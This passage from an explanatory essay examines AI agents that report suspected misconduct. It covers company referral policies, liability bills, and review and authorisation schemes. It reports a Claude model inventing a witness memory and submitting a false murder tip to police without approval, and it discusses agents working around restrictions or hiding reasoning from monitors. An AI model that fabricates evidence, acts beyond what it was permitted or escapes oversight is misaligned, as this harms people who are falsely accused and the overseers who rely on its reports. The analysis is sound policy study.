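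Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, but the company has not published a threshold for making such reports. Brinsa objects that outsiders can't find out from published material who decides, how quickly, or against what threshold. OpenAI's criteria are more informative, but they don't state a probability either. Two reviewers could faithfully apply OpenAI's words "imminent and credible" and still disagree about the same chat, as content moderators often do when they apply written rules.

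Reports can also come too late. The Korean police arrived eight days after the message, and Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday to call the police in San Francisco. Someone who meant to carry out a threat would have had time to act. Human review protects people from false reports but also causes delay, and when a threat is imminent, a correct report that arrives late may do no more good than no report.

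### A false tip from a website test

In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder without human approval. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was a police site that collects information about unsolved killings, and the model filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the tip and Anthropic's explanation. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

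The model invented a memory to complete an exercise. It had no evidence and had not concluded that anyone was guilty, so the case is not a failed judgment of misconduct and can't show how well AI systems make such judgments. A model that passed every test of its judgment on ledgers could still invent a memory in this way.

The case does show that a false report can reach the police without anyone noticing. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police learned on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the tip, that a machine had sent them false evidence. They called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the testing process. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the company also turned off Claude's internet access during all internal tests until it could confirm that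 its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

The tip did little harm because it ended up in spam and never reached homicide detectives. Officials haven't explained why it went to spam. A spam filter that discards a false tip because of how it arrived would discard a true one too. If an agent with strong evidence of bribery reported it to an anti-corruption agency through a public form, that report might also end up in spam. An authorised channel would let the recipient know that the report came from an AI, which model sent it and whom to ask about the evidence.

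The tip also named nobody. If the model had invented a name, detectives who believed the tip might have questioned an innocent person about a murder, and that person would have had no way to learn that the witness was a program. Developers can prevent such reports by restricting what a model may submit and by checking its actions promptly, and neither measure requires the model to have better judgment.

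### Reports by the hundred thousand

Technology companies have been reporting suspected images of child sexual abuse for much longer. American law requires them to report such material, once they know of it, to the CyberTipline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs this service and passes reports on to the police. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. That is roughly 300 times the rate at which it referred users to the police over possible violence.

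The rates differ partly because some reports rest on stronger evidence than others. Software can compare an uploaded picture with a database of known abuse images, and a match is strong evidence by itself, so a company can report it without anyone looking at the picture. New pictures are harder to assess because the software has to judge what they show. The police decide what to do with a report, but the company may already have closed the user's account.

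Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received about 205,700 reports from the American centre in 2024 and found just over half of them relevant under German criminal law. Investigators substantiate a similar share of allegations, 44%, at the median organisation with a staff hotline. The other German reports weren't all false accusations, since some material is illegal in one country and legal in another. But officers still had to go through about 99,000 reports that could not lead to a prosecution in Germany.

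The best evidence about people wrongly reported comes from individual stories. In 2022, Kashmir Hill wrote in The New York Times about a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for everything in the account, investigated, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, and he lost his email, his phone number and years of family photographs.

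Google's staff check such flags before the company reports anyone, so a person presumably approved this report. The reviewer could see the picture but did not know the nurse had asked for it, just as the exporter's agent can see the payments but not the broker's contract.

The police cleared the father, but the most lasting harm came from Google's decision to close his account. Estimates of the harm of a false report therefore have to include what the company does to the accused, and whether it reverses this when investigators find nothing. If Google had restored the account after the police cleared him, the same mistaken judgment would have done much less damage. A company that deploys a reporting agent could promise in advance to reverse such measures, for example by releasing a broker's frozen payments as soon as an inquiry clears her.

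### Cases that nobody hears about

None of these stories yields an error rate. To calculate the share of reports that are right, one needs the outcome of every report, including those that the police dropped without telling anyone. To calculate how much danger a company misses, one also needs the conversations it never reported. Imagine two companies that each refer 200 users to the police in three months:

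| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users reported | 160 | 10 |
| Harmless users reported | 40 | 190 |
| Dangerous users not reported | 1 | 20 |
| Share of reports that are right | 80% | 5% |
| Share of dangerous users reported | 99% | 33% |

The same news could come out about both companies: an arrest, a man who said he was joking, and a killer whom the company had failed to report. Company B would look no worse if investigators connected only one of its 20 missed attackers to a chatbot. Journalists hear about a case when a sheriff announces an arrest or an accused person is willing to talk. They seldom hear about a frightened user who says nothing after a police visit, or about a reviewer who correctly decided that a violent chat was a short story.

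Reports of threats are also harder to classify as founded or false than reports of fraud. When the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger, and the outcome looks the same either way. Even a complete list of outcomes would therefore leave many reports unclassified, whereas bank records can eventually establish whether an exporter paid bribes.

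OpenAI and Anthropic could publish much more than they do. They know how many conversations their software flagged and how many of those their staff reported, and they could ask the police what they found. They could also give a sample of flagged but unreported conversations to outside reviewers who don't know what the company decided. If the reviewers would have reported many of them, the company's threshold for reporting is higher than theirs or its staff are overlooking evidence. This would compare the company's decisions with those of human experts who had read the same conversations, though it would not show who was dangerous.

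## Legal and philosophical arguments: who answers for a wrong report?

When OpenAI refers a user to the police, members of its staff have read the messages and decided to do so. If the exporter's agent writes to an anti-corruption agency by itself and the broker turns out to be honest, no person decided to send the mistaken report. Philosophers call this an *accountability gap* or responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Some supporters of a higher standard think the gap is reason enough to demand more of an AI than of an expert who has to answer for her mistakes.

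### Where the gap comes from

Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He assumed that a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she knows enough to predict its behaviour and can control it. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. If a crane drops its load because of a bad weld, the maker is responsible, and if the operator ignored the weight limit, the operator is. But Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, because that behaviour comes from experience and not from rules that a programmer wrote. He concluded that blaming either of them would be unjust.

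Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and attacks soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible, because the programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine would be pointless when it can't suffer. Since he held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

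These arguments apply only partly to large language models. Most models stop learning before customers use them, so a developer can test the exact version it sells. It can't predict which firm the agent will wrongly accuse, but it may know that the agent accuses about 1 honest firm in 100. Others can fairly criticise a developer that releases the agent knowing this, as they can a drug company that sells a medicine with known side effects. The gap in responsibility is widest for mistakes that careful testing would not have revealed.

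### Does less accountability call for more accuracy?

A bookkeeper who may have to defend her report will take care before making it. If it is wrong anyway, the compliance officer can question her and perhaps find the mistake, her employer can dismiss her if she was reckless, and the broker can sue her if she lied. Dismissal and lawsuits don't work on an AI agent, which has no job or money to lose. The compliance officer can still question it, but this is less useful because the exporter can't check the agent's explanation against its internal workings. *AIs as Whistleblowers* lists how reviewers should put follow-up questions to an AI as an unsolved problem. The broker therefore has less protection against a wrong report from the agent than from an equally accurate bookkeeper, and greater accuracy would make up for this.

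Part of this argument counts the accountant's fear of the consequences twice. If she and the agent each wrongly report 1% of lawful firms, her rate already reflects the care that fear made her take. The agent's lack of fear is therefore no reason to require a lower rate from it.

The loss of questioning matters because it makes each false report more harmful. Suppose questioning a human accuser clears half of the wrongly accused before they suffer lasting harm, and nobody can question the agent. F is then twice as large for the agent. If F = 1 and M = 4 for the accountant, her threshold is 0.2 and the agent's is 2/6, or about 0.33. This difference supports a somewhat higher standard for the agent, but a company could remove it by having someone investigate the report thoroughly.

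Greater accuracy makes false reports rarer, but it does not remove the injustice that troubled Sparrow. A broker wrongly accused by a nearly perfect AI agent still has nobody to hold responsible. If that is the problem with AI reports, it remains even if only one report in a million is false, and the remedy is to make some person or company responsible.

Human reporters also escape blame more often than the argument assumes. The law mainly punishes liars, and whistleblower laws protect people who reasonably believed what they reported. Most anonymous reporters never return to answer questions. When an AI's report resembles a lie or a reckless accusation, there is often a person behind it, such as a rival who forged the invoices or an executive who deployed an untested agent. Even the invented murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police came from a test that people at Anthropic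 set up.

### Making a company pay

Lawmakers can close much of the gap by making a company liable for its agent's mistakes. Liability doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the particular mistake. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if the dog had never bitten anyone before.

American courts have not yet decided which company would pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who is liable for the damage agents do, or how careful developers have to be. Both the developer and the user influence what a model does. In the exporter's case, the developer trained the agent to recognise bribery, and the exporter gave it the ledger without the broker's contract. The uncertainty matters more because senior figures around President Trump, including the Treasury secretary, prefer existing liability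 law to new safety rules.

The bill that comes closest to covering the broker is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives are drafting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill would also impose civil penalties for violations and leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

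How much this would help someone falsely accused depends on the words "unintended" and "third parties". The broker never chose to use the agent, so she is clearly a third party. The manager who typed the request may not be, though the agent could accuse him too. If a developer forbids its models to report anyone, any report they make is unintended. If it trains them to report bribery, it intends the reports, and only the mistakes are unintended. On a narrow reading of "unintended", a developer that tried to prevent reports would be liable for a rare failure, while one that built an agent to make accusations would not be liable for a false one.

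Other proposals divide responsibility differently. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. A discussion draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn has separate sections on the liability of developers and of deployers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit, wrote a model bill for legislators to adapt, which would let courts hold developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable". The broker could then recover her whole loss from either company, and each company's final share would depend on its contribution to the harm. The bill would also void contracts in which a developer shifts its liability onto the businesses that buy from it. That would protect the exporter if the developer's terms of service made the exporter responsible for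 everything.

Legislators must also decide what an injured person has to prove. Under negligence law, the broker would have to show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. When everyone has been careful, the victim bears the loss. Courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for an agent that judges misconduct, and they might well compare the agent with a competent professional. Something like the expert-human standard could then become law without any legislature voting for it.

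Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful, so courts need no accuracy standard. The company would decide how accurate to make its agent, knowing it would pay for each mistake. But another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) reserves strict liability for catastrophic harms, and a broker's lost contracts are not catastrophic.

Product liability law would be an awkward fit too, because it developed mainly for injuries and damaged property, and a wrongly accused broker mostly loses income and reputation. The usual remedy for those losses is a defamation suit, in which the accuser's state of mind often matters, and it is unclear whose state of mind a court would examine if the accuser were an AI agent. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would apply product liability to AI systems, allowing private parties and attorneys general to sue developers over defective design or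 a failure to warn, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls there for liability rules.

Any of these laws could make agents report too little. A wrongly accused broker knows whom to sue, but the victims of a bribe that an agent overlooked may never learn that it saw the evidence. Suppose a company pays for all the harm from false reports (F) but only a share s of the harm from missed ones (M). It pays least if the agent reports only when the probability of misconduct is above F/(F + sM). With F = 1 and M = 4, that threshold is 0.2 if the company pays for both kinds of harm in full. The threshold rises to 0.5 if the company pays for only a quarter of the harm from missed reports, and if it pays for none, it pays least when the agent never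 reports. Lawmakers have kept people willing to report by excusing their honest mistakes, but doing the same for agents would reopen part of the gap that liability was meant to close.

### Insuring the harm

Insurance could compensate the broker without a long argument over fault. The insurer would also have a reason to find out how often the agent is wrong, because it has to set a premium.

Correlated errors make this harder. In the example of 5,000 firms that pay fast-track fees, suppose each false report costs $20,000 to put right. If the firms rely on independent accountants, an insurer can expect claims of about $1 million. If they share one model, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay $100 million at once. It would charge extra for that risk or limit its cover, which could leave brokers without compensation when the greatest number need it. Even if a broker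 is compensated, her customers may not learn that she was innocent.

### Requiring a signature

A company could instead require a named person to sign each report. The report would then be hers, and the ordinary rules for human reporters would apply. The *RISE Act of 2025* (Office of Senator Lummis, 2025), an American bill, would encourage a similar arrangement by giving some developers immunity from civil suits. PYMNTS explains that the immunity would cover only the use of their products by licensed professionals. The developer would first have to publish the model's key design specifications and a description of the model, called a model card, so that the professionals know what they are relying on.

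A signature closes the gap only if the signer meets Matthias's conditions for responsibility. She must be able to see the contract as well as the agent's summary, and be free to refuse to sign. If she has to sign 200 reports in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the company could blame her for mistakes she had no real chance to catch.

### Checking reports instead of perfecting them

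Slavkovik and colleagues propose procedures for sorting an AI's reports and investigating the serious ones, so that safety doesn't depend on the AI always being right. The procedures cover monitoring, authorised channels, screening, and protection against retaliation and abuse. They would apply, for example, if the exporter's agent sent the ledger to the compliance officer and alleged that the board had approved bribes.

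The monitoring system records who sent the message, about whom, when, through which channel and with what evidence. It then identifies which rules the agent broke, especially duties of secrecy. Slavkovik and colleagues regard whistleblowing as rule-breaking that is sometimes justified, so a message that breaches no confidence doesn't count as whistleblowing.

Next, the system checks that the agent chose the right channel for the urgency of the matter, and screening tests whether the agent had access to the evidence and whether its claim is coherent. A report that passes is protected and investigated. The system treats any other breach of secrecy through a reporting channel as an unauthorised disclosure, imposes a sanction, and records the misuse so that staff can later review that channel's controls. An agent that goes straight to a regulator without an urgent reason can therefore be sanctioned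 even if the bribery is real.

For protected reports, few people see the evidence, and the system replaces the sender's name with a pseudonym. It stores the real identity in a vault that only designated investigators may open, and it logs each time they do.

These protections suit employees better than agents. A pseudonym shields an employee from revenge. It could also keep a guilty company from retraining the agent that reported it, but the developer has to know which model made a mistake to correct it. Pseudonyms would also hide whether 40 reports came from copies of one model, unless investigators opened the vault. The sanctions are vague too. A fine or a dismissal can't deter an agent, so a useful sanction would have to involve retraining it, taking away its tools or penalising the company behind it. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that the law has yet to settle who is liable for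 wrongful whistleblowing, or whether it protects engineers who build whistleblowing machines.

The procedures also cover only reports about the "producer", which here includes the organisation that deploys the agent. To avoid "random snitching", Slavkovik and colleagues treat a disclosure about a user as an exception to confidentiality, like a doctor's decision to reveal what a patient said. That distinction is sensible for a smart speaker in someone's home but harder to apply at the exporter. A report of the bribes is about the producer if the board approved them, and about the user if the manager acted alone. The payments look the same in the ledger either way, so the agent may not know which rules apply.

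### Giving reports little weight at first

*AIs as Whistleblowers*, which aims for AI reporters no worse than human ones, also relies on reviewers. It would have AI systems that already do other work inside AI companies report misconduct, rather than build special systems to look for it. Companies would give the reports little weight at first, and more once evaluations showed they were reliable.

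Giving an agent's reports little weight works well when reviewers can easily check the evidence. In one of the post's examples, an agent working on a training pipeline finds that an outside account has access to unreleased models. It traces the change to its own user, who has also turned off the alerts for unauthorised access. A reviewer can open the same permissions file and see the account, so the agent's reliability hardly matters. She could also check the bribery case, though it would take longer because she would have to obtain the contract and perhaps question the broker. Giving reports little weight does harm mainly when the agent's word is the only evidence, for instance because the user has deleted the logs.

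Measuring reliability need not take long. A company has to investigate about 100 of an agent's reports to estimate what share are correct, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is far fewer than the 300,000 innocent cases needed to show that an agent almost never accuses anyone wrongly. But a developer may replace the model every few months, and the company would then have to measure again.

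By the post's own account, its proposal creates new risks. To keep a guilty user from noticing an investigation, an AI may need a workspace that the user can't see and may have to hide some of its reasoning. A misaligned AI could use the same privacy to scheme. Under the proposal, monitors could therefore see both the workspace and the hidden reasoning, which protects the company only as long as the monitors are trustworthy. Employees who know that an AI may be compiling evidence about them could also start to distrust one another.

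### Whether reviewers would cope and stay independent

Reviewers can substitute for accuracy to some extent. Suppose they stop a fraction r of false reports before these do harm, and wrongly dismiss a fraction d of true ones. Leaving aside the cost of their time, an agent should report when

p > (1 − r)F / [(1 − r)F + (1 − d)M].

The table applies this to an action with F = 9 and M = 1, such as calling the police. The figures for the reviewers are invented.

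| Reviewers | False reports stopped | True reports dismissed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 0.53 |
| Overloaded | 50% | 50% | 0.90 |
| Loyal to the wrongdoer | 90% | 100% | Never report |

When reviewers are careful, the agent can report cases where misconduct is only slightly more likely than not. Overloaded reviewers who dismiss half of the reports unread don't change that threshold, because they discard true and false reports alike. Reviewers who protect the wrongdoer make reporting useless, even if they treat everyone else fairly.

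A company could relieve overloaded reviewers by having a second AI sort the reports. Because models tend to make the same mistakes, the second AI should look at different evidence from the first, such as the port's records.

Independence is harder to secure. The exporter pays its compliance officer, and an AI company pays the people who would read reports about it. *AIs as Whistleblowers* warns that a company could secretly sabotage its own reporting channels. Slavkovik and colleagues address this by letting reports go to an outside auditor, and then a regulator, when internal compliance fails to act. AI companies may soon have such auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Neither measure gives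 the auditors or evaluators the job of reading an AI's reports, and neither would help at a machinery exporter.

### Authority before accuracy

On another view, whether anyone has authorised an AI to act matters more than how accurate its judgment is or how good the reviewers are. A neighbour who correctly believes that a man is hiding stolen goods may not break into his house to find them, but a police officer with a warrant may search it. The officer's authority comes from her office and the warrant, so she need not be a better judge of evidence than the neighbour. She also answers to her superiors and a court.

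Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, takes this position. It puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of its task, and would have a model fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027.

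Under such a rule, an agent that lacks permission to open the legal department's files must leave the payments unreconciled and explain why. It may not look for a password, however sure it is that the contract would settle the matter. It can still refuse to take part in bribery. The rule also doesn't require the agent to be highly accurate. If the exporter authorises it to flag suspicious payments internally, it may do so even if an accountant would judge them better.

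Supporters of the rule can point out that when a model gets around a restriction, people cannot reliably tell at the time whether its reason is good or bad. If models never get around restrictions, any attempt is a sign that something has gone wrong. People would lose that warning if an AI broke rules whenever it judged its principal to be corrupt, even if its judgments were usually right.

Critics object that the rule protects principals who are wrongdoers themselves. If the board approved the bribes, it can deny the agent a reporting channel and give the work to a more compliant system when the agent refuses. The board has less power over its employees, because whistleblower laws protect them when they report the board. A company that replaced its accountants with obedient agents would lose the people most likely to expose its misconduct.

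The objection is serious, but it is a stronger argument against leaving authority with the suspected principal than against requiring authority. A legislature could require companies to give their AI agents a channel to an outside body, and a developer could prevent customers from turning it off. *AIs as Whistleblowers* suggests that regulation may be necessary, since companies have little incentive to deploy an AI that could report them.

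That still leaves cases in which the developer is the wrongdoer, or every channel is compromised and the law provides no other. Allowing an agent to break the rules only in these cases would require it to decide for itself that its principals were corrupt and the channels useless. That would be a judgment of misconduct about even more people, probably on weaker evidence. Anyone who could forge that evidence could also turn the agent against an honest company. Without this exception, some real misconduct will go unreported unless a person finds it.
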